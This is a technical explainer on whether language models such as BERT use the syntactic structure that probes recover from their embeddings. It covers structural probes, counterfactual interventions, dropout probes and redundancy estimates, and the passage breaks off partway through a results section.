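# Do language models use the syntax they encode? Dropout probes and the link between probe accuracy and performance

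## How syntax is read out of a language model, and what it would mean for the model to use it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words given the words around them. It learns from plain text, without grammar rules or parsed sentences, but predicting text well still seems to require some grammar. The sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", and a model that relied on that string alone would predict a continuation about an empty store, even though the chef is the one out of food. Hewitt's 2019 essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses this sentence to explain why a network might learn to represent syntax simply because it helps with prediction.

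Researchers can recover much of a sentence's grammatical structure from a language model's internal vectors by using a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from those vectors. Whether the language model uses this structure is a separate question and harder to test.

### Layers, embeddings and two kinds of prediction

A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Most models split rarer words into pieces, and researchers average the pieces' vectors before probing. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every word's vector by mixing in information from other words. In a middle layer, the vector for "saw" is therefore different in "the girl saw the boy" and in "the carpenter's saw". A word's vector at a given layer is its embedding, which many papers call a hidden state. BERT-base, the smaller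 version of a model that Google released in 2018, has twelve layers and embeddings of 768 numbers. BERT-large has twenty-four layers and embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

BERT is a masked model, trained largely by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a left-to-right model and predicts each word from the words before it, as most chatbots do today. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", BERT's embedding of "saw" can be influenced by "telescope". GPT-2 computes its embedding of "saw" from only "The girl saw" and never revises it. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, found it puzzling that such embeddings could support a full parse, yet a standard probe recovered trees from GPT-2 almost as well as from BERT models of similar size.

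### Dependency trees

The syntactic structure is usually a dependency tree. Each word attaches to one other word, its head, except the root, which is normally the main verb. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory behind the most widely used convention for drawing these trees, which linguists have applied to more than a hundred languages. The convention links content words directly to each other and attaches grammatical words to them. In the telescope sentence, "saw" is the root, "girl" and "boy" attach to "saw", and "with" and the last "the" attach to "telescope".

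In "the girl saw the boy with the telescope", "telescope" attaches to "saw" if the girl is looking through the telescope and to "boy" if the boy is carrying it. This is called attachment ambiguity. Two measures capture the difference between the readings. The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them in the syntax tree, and the depth of a word is its distance from the root.

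| | The girl has the telescope | The boy has the telescope |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from "saw" to "telescope" | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from "boy" to "telescope" | 2 | 1 |
| Distance from "girl" to "telescope" | 2 | 3 |
| Depth of "telescope" | 1 | 2 |

The two trees share six of their seven edges. But 15 of the 28 distances between pairs of words differ, each by one, because "with" and "the" move along with "telescope".

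These figures depend on the convention. Under the older Stanford Dependencies, the preposition sits between the noun and the word it modifies in the tree, so the path runs from "saw" through "with" to "telescope", and every number in the table goes up by one. Universal Dependencies dropped this so that a language that marks the same relation with a word ending gets the same tree as English, as its *case* page explains. The choice doesn't cause problems within a study, but it makes raw distances from different papers hard to compare.

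Two other ambiguities appear repeatedly in experiments. The first concerns coordination, or what "and" joins. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ____ tall", the blank could hold "were", meaning the man saw that both of them were tall, or "was", meaning the man saw the girl and, separately, the dog was tall. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) attaches later members of a coordination to the first one. With "were", "dog" therefore attaches to "girl", and the distance between them is 1. With "was", the path runs from "girl" to "saw" to "tall" to "dog", a distance of 3.

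The other ambiguity is called NP/Z because the verb's object can be either a noun phrase (NP) or absent (zero, Z). In "When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran", the vet may be what the dog scratched. The second half of the sentence then needs a subject, such as "she", in the blank. Or the dog could just be scratching, and the vet is the one who ran. The blank then takes an adverb such as "immediately". The distance from "scratched" to "vet" in the parse tree is 1 in the first reading and 2 in the second.

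Sentences like these are useful because the words are the same under both readings. If a model's choice between "was" and "were" shifts when something inside it changes, the wording cannot be the cause. The telescope sentence has no blank to fill, so experimenters follow it with the question "Who had the telescope?"

### The structural probe

Most of this research builds on the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They asked whether the geometry of a model's embeddings encodes whole syntax trees, and not just isolated facts such as parts of speech. An embedding has to hold a great deal besides syntax, so raw distances between embeddings would not match distances in the tree. Hewitt and Manning hypothesized that a single linear map, the same for every sentence, picks out a part of the space where the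 distances do match.

Write $h_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th word at some layer, and $B$ for the matrix of the linear map. The probe's predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is the squared length of their difference after mapping:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$, and only $B$, to bring these predictions close to the true tree distances $d_T$ in a corpus of hand-parsed sentences:

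$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i,w_j) - \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 \Big|$$

Here $\ell$ indexes sentences and $|s_\ell|$ is the length of sentence $\ell$. A sentence of $n$ words has $n^2$ ordered pairs, so dividing by $n^2$ stops long sentences from dominating. The language model stays frozen throughout.

Hewitt and Manning report that squaring the distances worked better in practice, and there is also a geometric reason to do it. Suppose the root, "saw", is at the origin, each edge of the tree has its own unit vector at right angles to all the others, and each word sits at the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. Let $e_1$ belong to the edge above "boy" and $e_2$ to the edge above "telescope". If the boy has the telescope, "telescope" sits at $e_1+e_2$, and its squared distance is 2 from "saw" and 1 from "boy". If the girl has it, "telescope"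 sits at $e_2$, and the squared distances are 1 and 2. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distances match the table exactly. Unsquared distances cannot match it, because when the girl has the telescope, "girl", "boy" and "telescope" are all one step from "saw" and two steps from each other, and no three points in ordinary space can be at distance 1 from a common centre and 2 from one another.

A second probe of the same design, with its own matrix $B$, predicts a word's depth in the parse tree as the squared length $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$ of its mapped embedding. Depth gives each link between words a direction, which distance alone does not, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

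Hewitt and Manning turn the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total length. If the probe puts "telescope" at 1.2 from "saw", 1.7 from "boy" and further from every other word, the tree links it to "saw". They score the predicted tree by its undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the true tree's edges that it contains, ignoring their direction.

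On the *Wall Street Journal* sentences of the Penn Treebank, the best layer of BERT-large reached a UUAS of 82.5 and the best layer of BERT-base 79.8. ELMo, an earlier model of a different design, reached 77.0. Linking every word to its neighbour in a chain scored 48.9; on the telescope sentence, the chain gets four of the seven edges right. The most informative baseline is a network with random, untrained weights on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, because it gave the probe just as much to work with but had learned nothing about combining words. It scored 59.8, so we can credit only about 23 of BERT-large's 82.5 points to training. That is still a large gap, and Hewitt and Manning found that the untrained network's trees mostly differed only slightly from the chain.

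A probe might score well because it learned to parse, with the model contributing little. Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised for this. They gave words random labels, which a probe can only memorise, and compared its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the real property. Linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels, as they should, while more flexible probes often memorised them well. The structural probe is linear, and Hewitt and Manning saw no further gain once its map had 64 or 128 output dimensions, out of the 1,024 available in BERT-large.

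A tree can score well on UUAS and still get the meaning of an ambiguous sentence wrong, which matters for any test built on such sentences. If a predicted tree attaches "telescope" to the wrong word, six of its seven edges are still right. That is a score of 86 per cent, above BERT-large's average. Averages also hide differences between kinds of edge. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) shows that probe success varies between grammatical relations and depends on the distance between head and dependent in the sentence. In the telescope example, that distance is five places if "telescope" attaches to "saw" and three if it attaches to "boy".

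The structural probe, which dates from 2019, is still in use. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) pairs it with a later extension, the Polar Probe, which also recovers the direction and grammatical label of each edge. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) fitted the original design, with 64 output dimensions, to thirteen left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

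### Why a good score is only a correlation

To compute a UUAS for layer 15, the experimenter runs sentences through the first fifteen layers, collects the embeddings, and fits $B$ to match a treebank. Deleting the layers above would leave the model unable to predict anything, but it would not change the score. The score therefore cannot be evidence about what those layers do with the embeddings they receive. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method, and adds that early work largely assumed that models use what probes find.

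Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, give a clean way to state the problem. Split the model $M$ at layer $k$:

$$M = M_{k+} \circ M_{k-}$$

The lower part of the model, $M_{k-}$, turns the sentence into embeddings $z_k$, and the upper part, $M_{k+}$, turns $z_k$ into a prediction. Let $z_p$ be the features of $z_k$ that the probe relies on, and $z_m$ the features that the upper layers rely on. A high probe score guarantees that $z_p$ carries information about syntax, but not that $z_p$ and $z_m$ overlap.

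A linear probe and the model may depend on different directions in the embedding. A probe that maps 1,024 dimensions to 64 discards at least 960 independent directions. Moving the embedding along any of them leaves the probe's parse unchanged but may completely change the model's prediction. The probe may also depend on directions that the upper layers don't use.

Finding syntax in an embedding is also not very surprising because, as Tucker, Qian and Levy point out, the sentence itself contains the syntactic information. A network that keeps good track of a sentence's words and their order has kept the information from which a parse can be derived, even if it never needs one. The structural probe shows that the parse is available in an unusually simple form, which makes it more plausible that the model uses the parse but doesn't establish that it does.

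### What "use" means

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, offer a formal definition. Suppose $z_{dep}$ is the part of the embedding that represents the dependency structure. The model uses syntax if

$$\nabla_{z_{dep}} M_{k+}(z) \neq 0$$

This means that a small change to that part of the embedding changes the output. The condition is weak on its own, because almost any disturbance inside a neural network changes its output by some amount. A model that answered "the judge" when its parse of the telescope sentence changed would meet it. Their experiments test for a stronger condition, that the output moves in the direction the new parse requires. It should move towards "were" when "and" joins the girl to the dog, and towards "was" when it does not.

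The general idea is mediation. Syntax mediates a prediction if the input affects the output by way of the model's internal representation of syntax. The term comes from statistics, where researchers separate a drug's direct effect from the effect that runs through something else, such as patients taking aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models, treating parts of the network as the intermediate step, in a study of gender bias in how models continue phrases like "The nurse said that". Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the quantity of interest, the indirect effect, as

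$$IE = m(x \mid z=z_1) - m(x \mid do(z=z_2))$$

where $x$ is the input, $m$ is some measure of the output, $z_1$ is the value the mediator takes on its own, and $do(z=z_2)$ means that the experimenter reaches in and sets it to another.

In the telescope case, $x$ is the sentence together with the question of who had the telescope, and $m$ is the probability that the model answers "the boy". Suppose the model's internal parse attaches "telescope" to "boy", and $m$ is 0.8. The experimenter changes the embeddings to represent the other parse, without changing the input, and reruns the upper layers. If $m$ falls to 0.3, the indirect effect is 0.5 and the parse mediates the answer. If $m$ stays at 0.8, the model reached the answer another way. For example, it could have picked the nearest noun before "with the telescope", which is "boy", without using a parse.

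The difficult step is setting $z$ to $z_2$, because nobody knows in advance which numbers in the embedding encode the parse. Researchers use a probe to guide the change, altering the embedding until the probe decodes a different parse that they have chosen. The result is called a counterfactual embedding.

Intervening on a parse could also change representations in later layers without changing the word the model predicts. Chen and Chin distinguish between a representation that is causally active, meaning that changing it changes later representations, and one that the model's behaviour relies on. They test whether representations are causally active, but not whether the model's behaviour relies on them.

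### Three claims that often run together

"The model knows syntax" can mean that the model encodes syntax, in that a probe can recover the tree from its embeddings. It can also mean that the model uses syntax, in that the encoded tree mediates a given prediction. Or it can suggest that readable syntax makes a model better, so one with a higher UUAS should also handle grammar better.

There is strong evidence that language models encode syntax, at least for the average edge in English newspaper text. The following sections assume this and test the claims about use and performance.

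A claim that a model uses syntax applies only to that model and to one kind of prediction. A model could rely on its parse of a sentence to choose between "was" and "were" but not to answer questions, so we can't assume that a result for one task holds for another.

Showing that a model encodes syntax, or even uses it, does not show that models with higher probe accuracy perform better. Two models might both use the parse to choose the verb, but one might store its trees in a form that a linear map recovers more easily. Their UUAS would then differ even though their grammatical skill was the same. Testing the link requires many models and an independent measure of grammatical skill, such as whether each model gives a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in a minimal pair (two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect). The early reports on probing in general that Belinkov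 collects disagreed. Vanmassenhove, Du and Way found in 2017 that how well a probe did failed to match how well the translation system it was probing did. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that models' predictions tended to be consistent with a property when that property was easy to extract.

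## The view that syntax is used but ordinary probes miss it

To find out whether a model uses its internal parse, researchers have to change the parse and see whether the output changes to match. In 2021, Tucker and colleagues did this with two versions of BERT. The ordinary masked model's predictions changed to match the new parse, but those of a version fine-tuned for question answering barely changed, which suggested that it did not use syntax for that task.

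In 2022, Tucker and colleagues offered another explanation. BERT may hold the same syntactic information in several parts of an embedding. A probe can score well using only one of those parts, and the model may depend on a different one. An edit guided by that probe would then change the parse the probe recovers but not the copy the model uses, so the output would stay the same even though the model uses syntax. To address this, they used a dropout probe, which has to rely on all the informative parts at once, and found that edits guided by it did change the output of a question-answering model.

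Both papers treat intervention as the right test, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the wider field, supports them. It describes what a probe can decode as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use, and says that interventions go a long way towards showing that language models represent syntactic features.

### Changing the parse inside the model

The method starts with a trained probe and an ambiguous sentence, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling". The experimenter runs the sentence through the first $k$ layers to get the embeddings $z_k$, chooses one of the two parses as the target $p$, and makes a working copy $z'$ of the embeddings. The probe's loss $L$ measures how far the parse it recovers from $z'$ is from the target. The experimenter then lowers this loss by adjusting the embeddings in many small steps:

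$$z' \leftarrow z' - \eta\,\nabla_{z'} L(f(z'),\,p)$$

Here $f$ is the probe and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_{z'}L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the embeddings increases, so a small step in the opposite direction brings the probe's output closer to the target. This is gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the probe, except that it changes the embeddings and keeps the probe's weights fixed. The result is a counterfactual embedding, which the model's remaining layers turn into a prediction.

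In the plural parse ("the boy and the dog were falling"), "boy" and "dog" are one edge apart instead of three. If this parse is the target, gradient descent pushes the probe's estimate of the distance between them towards 1.

Tucker and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each number it adjusts, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They stopped when 5,000 updates in a row had not lowered the loss. In brief trials, limits as low as 50 updates gave similar results.

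The procedure somewhat resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image until a classifier mislabels it. If such edits can make a network produce any output, a changed output proves little. But both target parses are legitimate readings of the sentence, so the edit isn't pushing the model towards a mistake. The search also uses only the probe's loss, not the model's output, so nothing in it steers the model towards "were" when the target is the plural parse. If the output still moves that way, the simplest explanation is that the probe and the upper layers depend on some of the same features.

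### What the edits did to BERT's predictions

The 2021 experiments used two versions of BERT-large. The masked model was a standard release. The question-answering model was fine-tuned, or trained further, on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, where the task is to pick out the part of a text that answers a question. It outputs one probability distribution over where the answer starts and another over where it ends. The experiments tested each model on two sets of ambiguous sentences.

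| Model | Test set | Sentences | Example | Output measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Coordination | 243 | The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling. | Share of probability on plural words such as "were" |
| Masked | NP/Z | 60 | When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran. | Share of probability on adverbs |
| Question answering | Relative clause | 192 | The smart women and rich men who were corrupt paid the politician. Who was corrupt? | Probability that the answer starts in the first noun phrase |
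| Question answering | Prepositional phrase | 144 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | Probability that the answer starts in the first noun phrase |

In the relative-clause sentences, "who were corrupt" can describe both groups or only the rich men. An answer that covers both groups has to start at "the smart women", so the starting point shows which reading the model followed.

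Tucker and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on every layer of each model, using 5,000 Penn Treebank sentences. Two were Hewitt and Manning's linear depth and distance probes. The other two were distance probes, one with two layers and one with three, which can pick up non-linear patterns. All four recovered syntax well from both models.

In the masked model, edits made with the three-layer distance probe clearly shifted predictions towards words that fit the chosen parse. On the coordination sentences, an edit towards the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural words at layers 6 to 14, among others. Plural words were also more likely after that edit than after an edit towards the singular parse at every layer from 4 to 21. Similarly, on the NP/Z sentences, adverbs were more likely after an edit towards the adverb parse than after one towards the noun parse at layers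 5 to 19, and more likely than before the edit at layers 4 to 13. In one sentence where the model had originally predicted "it" or "they", an edit at layer 5 towards the adverb parse made words like "suddenly" more likely.

Edits made with the linear distance probe changed the model's output less than edits made with the multi-layer probes. Researchers had often recommended simple probes because a complex probe might do the parsing itself. But if the extra layers had only been parsing, edits made with them should not have changed the output more, so this result is some evidence against the recommendation.

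Edits with the depth probe did not consistently change the masked model's predictions, even though the two parses differ in depth. In the coordination example, "dog" has depth 3 under the plural parse and 2 under the singular one. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the model uses a distance-based representation of syntax and found no sign that it uses a depth-based one.

The question-answering model barely responded to edits made with any of the probes. Its output depended more on the layer at which the experimenters inserted an edit than on the parse they had edited towards, whereas a model that used syntax should show the reverse. On the relative-clause sentences, the probability of starting in the first noun phrase stayed between roughly 0.8 and 0.95 under either parse, even though the trees the probe recovered from the edited embeddings had the intended structure. Tucker and colleagues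 suggested that this model had not learned to use the syntax that the probes detected, but admitted that they couldn't prove it. They also cited Gauthier and Levy's 2019 finding that fine-tuning on specific tasks made a model's representations of language less like those of humans.

### How the null result could be a false negative

An edit that leaves the output unchanged has two possible explanations: the model does not use syntax, or the edit missed the part of the embedding that the model uses. Tucker and colleagues illustrate the second with a deliberately simple case. Suppose that $z_{dep}$ represents the dependency structure and that the embedding is just two identical copies of it, one after the other:

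$$z = [\,z_{dep^1},\; z_{dep^2}\,]$$

The upper layers of the model use only $z_{dep^1}$. The probe needs only one copy to predict the parse perfectly, and it happens to rely on $z_{dep^2}$. The gradient of the probe's loss with respect to $z_{dep^1}$ is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves that copy unchanged. After the edit, $z_{dep^2}$ represents the new parse, but $z_{dep^1}$ still represents the old one, so the model gives its original answer. The experimenter wrongly concludes that the model does not use syntax.

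The same thing can happen in two dimensions. The embeddings for one parse might cluster at the lower left of a graph and those for the other at the upper right, so that either a horizontal or a vertical line separates them perfectly. If the probe has learned the horizontal line and the model the vertical one, an edit guided by the probe moves a lower-left point straight up, across the probe's line but not the model's.

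The experimenter therefore learns much more when an edit shifts the output in the direction the new parse requires than when the output doesn't change. Such a shift means the edit has probably altered something the model uses. This argument applies as much to the depth probe's failure in the masked model as to the failure in question answering.

The simple case does not fully explain the 2021 results. Tucker, Qian and Levy trained a separate probe for each of BERT-large's 25 sets of embeddings, including the input vectors. If each probe had relied at random on one of two equal copies, about half would have relied on the copy that the model uses, and their edits should have worked. Redundancy can explain a failure across the whole network only if something systematically pushes ordinary probes towards information that the model does not use, or if the model relies on so many parts that no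 single probe reaches enough of them.

### How dropout changes the probe

Dropout is a technique for training neural networks that sets a random selection of a layer's inputs to zero at each step. Because any input may be missing, the network learns to rely on many of them. Tucker and colleagues placed a dropout layer in front of the probe. It masks a proportion $\alpha$ of the 768 numbers in a BERT-base embedding, with a new selection for each training batch. The idea came from imagining a large collection of probes, each with access to a different part of the embedding, which together would have to use every informative part. A single probe with dropout approximates this collection.

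The probe behind the dropout layer was an ordinary three-layer network with 1,024 units in each hidden layer. It trained for up to 100 passes through the data, while the 2021 probes stopped at 30. Dropout was switched off during editing. Editing stopped when the counterfactual loss, the probe's remaining error on the chosen parse, fell to a preset level, so a lower level meant a stronger intervention. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives a standard probe with the same architecture and training, which allowed a direct comparison.

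A linear probe shows with simple numbers why dropout should help. The real probes were non-linear, so this is only an illustration. Let $s$ be the property to predict, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the embedding contain two exact copies of it. The probe predicts $w_1 s + w_2 s$, and its average squared error is

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2$$

Any pair of weights that sums to 1 brings this to zero. Both (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) do so, even though (0, 1) places no weight on the copy that the model uses. The training objective doesn't favour either pair.

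Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, works out what dropout does to linear regression. In the usual version, the inputs that survive the masking grow by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, so that each input keeps the same average value. The expected squared error then gains a penalty on large weights, which statisticians know as a ridge penalty. For the two copies it becomes

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

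For a given sum, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w_1 = w_2 = \frac{1}{2 + \alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

which is 0.375 when $\alpha = 0.4$. Now suppose that the experimenter edits the embedding by gradient descent until the probe's output has risen by 1. The last column of the table shows how far the copy that the model uses has moved.

| Weights | Error without dropout | Error with dropout at 0.4 | Movement of the copy the model uses |
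|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (0.375, 0.375) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

The (0, 1) probe does badly under dropout because it loses the only input it uses four times in ten. Even a small amount of dropout rules this probe out. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the best weights are 0.474 each, which fits with Tucker and colleagues' report of consistent results over a wide range of positive rates. Dropout also shrinks the total weight, to 0.75 in the final row, so both copies have to move by 1.33 to raise the output by 1. That is further than they would move if the property itself had changed by 1, and the larger movement might disturb more than syntax.

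Some cases are more worrying for ordinary probes than exact copies. When two inputs are identical, plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays constant. Weights that begin at 0.1 and −0.1, for example, end at 0.6 and 0.4. A linear probe would reach weights of 0 and 1 only from an unlucky start in which they already differed by 1.

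Copies of unequal quality are more likely to cause trouble. Suppose the copy that the model uses has random noise with a variance of 0.1, and the other copy has noise with a variance of 0.01. The most accurate ordinary probe then puts a weight of 0.09 on the model's copy and 0.90 on the cleaner one. With dropout at 0.4, the best weights are closer, at 0.33 and 0.40. The ordinary probe's preference for the cleaner copy is the kind of systematic bias that would be needed to explain the 2021 failure, since an ordinary probe trained at any layer would favour whichever copy is easiest to read, even if the model uses a different one.

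Tucker and colleagues found that dropout made both distance and depth probes less accurate, and unequal copies may also explain why. They scored distance probes by rank correlation with the true distances, and depth probes by how often they identified the root of the sentence. The weights of 0.375 shrink every prediction by a quarter, but this preserves their order and would affect neither score. With noisy copies, dropout also moves weight onto the noisier input, and the correlation between prediction and truth falls from 0.995 to 0.989. On this account, the probes lose accuracy because dropout makes them use more of the embedding. Since dropout probes are less accurate, their larger effects cannot come simply from being better at parsing.

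Tucker and colleagues justify the design by arguing that a probe that uses every number informative about syntax must use all the syntactic numbers that the model uses, and possibly some others. An edit made through the probe should therefore change the copy of the syntactic information that the model uses, wherever it is in the embedding. But dropout only encourages the probe to use all the informative numbers. In the linear example, the penalty spreads weight according to how well each input predicts the parse, so a part of the embedding that carries little information about syntax would still get little weight.

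### Does BERT store syntax more than once?

The argument depends on redundancy, which the 2022 paper tested for directly. Tucker and colleagues took embeddings $Z$ from layer 4 of three versions of BERT-base, for the first 5,000 examples in the Penn Treebank. The three versions were a masked model, a question-answering model, and a model fine-tuned for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They split each embedding into its first 384 numbers, $Z_1$, and its last 384, $Z_2$, and estimated how much information each half contains about $D$, the word's depth in the parse tree.

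Their measure was mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Z;D) = H(D) - H(D \mid Z)$$

$H(D)$ is the entropy of depth, or the uncertainty about a word's depth before looking at its embedding, and $H(D \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a choice among $n$ equally likely outcomes has $\ln n$. If the two halves' information adds up to more than the information in the whole, some information must be present in both halves.

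| Model | First half | Second half | Whole embedding | Sum of halves minus whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In every model, the second half alone gave almost as much information about depth as the whole embedding. The overlap was largest in the question-answering model, where the 2021 edits had failed. The standard deviations over five runs were all below 0.2 nats, far too small to explain the overlap.

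The last column may understate the redundancy. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) separates redundancy, which is information available from either of two sources, from synergy, which is information available only from both together. Two copies of the same bit are purely redundant. Two random bits are purely synergistic when the task is to predict whether they differ, because neither bit helps alone but the pair gives the answer. In this framework, adding the information in each half and subtracting the information in the whole gives redundancy minus synergy. Synergy cannot be negative, so a difference of 2.1 nats implies at least 2.1 nats of redundancy, provided the estimates are right.

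However, the absolute figures are hard to accept. Information about a discrete variable cannot exceed its entropy, a limit that McAllester and Stratos (2018) use in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. An entropy of 2.8 nats requires at least 17 different depths, and with only 17 they would have to be almost equally common. Real sentences are much shallower. In *Mean Hierarchical Distance*, Jing and Liu (2015) measured the depth of words in the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank and found a mean of 3.41, leaving out roots and punctuation. A whole-number variable with that mean has an entropy of at most about 2.4 nats, and reaching 2.8 would take a mean of about 5.6. Jing and Liu used a different annotation scheme and gave every sentence equal weight regardless of length, so the true limit may be somewhat higher than 2.4, but most of the estimates still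 look too high.

The estimation method makes such errors plausible. Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for vectors of this size, so Tucker and colleagues used a neural estimator from Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. It trains a network $T$ to give high scores to true pairs, in which an embedding comes with its own word's depth, and low scores to shuffled pairs, in which the depth belongs to some other word. The easier they are to tell apart, the more information the embedding carries. The method relies on the inequality

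$$I(Z;D) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\!\left[e^{T}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. Training raises the right-hand side as far as it will go. (The 2022 paper prints the formula without the logarithm. That version would give estimates at least one nat too low, which would make the excess worse, so the omission is probably a slip in the text.)

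The inequality guarantees an underestimate only if the averages are exact. In practice they come from samples, and a few rare shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of $e^T$. McAllester and Stratos show that a sample will often miss such pairs, which makes the second term too small and the estimate too large. They also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof of how many samples the method needs. *CCMI* (2019), which proposes a different estimator, adds that the results are very sensitive to network size, batch size and learning rate.

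The comparison between halves and whole still has some value, because the estimator did not return the same figure for every input. It gave 2.2 for the first half of the masked model's embedding. If it rose to about 2.7 for any rich enough input, the comparison would be worthless, because two halves at that ceiling would always add up to more than one whole at the ceiling. Running the estimator on shuffled depths, where the right answer is zero, would show how much of the total is error.

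A more basic problem is that mutual information counts information in any form, however hard to extract. If 384 numbers are enough to identify the word and its sentence, each half of the embedding contains nearly all the information about depth, even if neither half stores anything like a tree. Some of the overlap may also have little to do with parsing. "The" usually hangs below a noun and is almost never the root, so recording the word's identity in both halves would produce shared information about depth. The false-negative argument holds only if syntactic information is present in two places in a form that both a probe and the upper layers can use. Tucker and colleagues claim only that some redundancy is present, and the test supports that claim.

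BERT's training gives a separate reason to expect redundancy. Its developers used dropout at a rate of 0.1, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and randomly removing features during training favours storing important information more than once. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT models with and without dropout and then tried to change facts stored in them. One editing method succeeded slightly more often on the models without dropout, although its success rate was above 99 per cent for both, and another method showed no significant difference. They hypothesise that dropout leads a model to store "multiple independent copies of facts". However, they tested facts rather than syntax, and they inferred the copies from the ease of editing without observing them. They also note that the developers of recent open models such as LLaMA report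 no dropout in training, so the redundancy that motivates dropout probes may be weaker in newer models than in BERT.

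## What dropout probes found in BERT

If ordinary probes miss the copy of the parse that a model uses, edits guided by a dropout probe should change the model's output where other edits did not. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues tested this prediction on four versions of BERT-base. The prediction held for the masked language model and the question-answering model but failed for the two models trained to judge inferences. A flaw in the inference test makes that failure hard to interpret.

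### Models and test sentences

All four models started from the same release of BERT-base, and the masked model was that release, unmodified. The question-answering model was further trained on version 2.0 of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which includes some questions that the text does not answer.

The other two models perform natural language inference. They label a pair of sentences as entailment if the first implies the second, contradiction if the first rules out the second, and neutral otherwise. One model trained on MNLI, a collection of roughly 390,000 such pairs from several genres. The other trained on MNLI plus HANS. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to expose models that guess the answer from superficial cues. The two models scored 86 and 93 per cent on their respective test sets.

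Tucker and colleagues trained two three-layer probes for each layer of every model, one for distance and one for depth, on parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank. They repeated the training with five random seeds and varied the dropout rate $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9. With steps of 0.1, a twelve-layer model requires 1,200 probes, or about forty hours of computing at the reported two minutes per probe.

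| Model | Test set | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Coordination | 243 | The man saw the girl and the dog ____ tall. |
| Masked | NP/Z | 150 | When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran. |
| Question answering | Coordination | 256 | The stranger saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall? |
| Question answering | Relative clause | 192 | The women and the men who were desperate bribed the politician. Who was desperate? |
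| Question answering | Prepositional phrase | 256 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? |
| Question answering | Agreement | 288 | The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green? |
| Inference | HANS | 486 | The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced. |

There was also a set of ambiguous prompts for the inference models. The coordination set for question answering was new, since Tucker and colleagues had not used one in 2021.

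The question-answering and inference models take a two-part input, and the edits changed only the embeddings of the ambiguous sentence, not those of the question or of the second sentence in an inference pair. In the later layers, the unedited embeddings may already contain information drawn from the original parse, which an edit to the ambiguous sentence can no longer change. This may be one reason edits at early layers usually had more effect.

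### The masked model

For the coordination sentences, Tucker and colleagues added up the probabilities of five words and measured the share belonging to the three that fit the plural parse: "were", "are" and "as". The other two were "was" and "is". "As" fits the plural parse because in "saw the girl and the dog as tall", "tall" describes both the girl and the dog.

As in 2021, edits through ordinary distance probes moved the predictions towards the chosen parse, while edits through ordinary depth probes had little or no effect. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, edits through both kinds of probe shifted the predictions much more in the expected directions.

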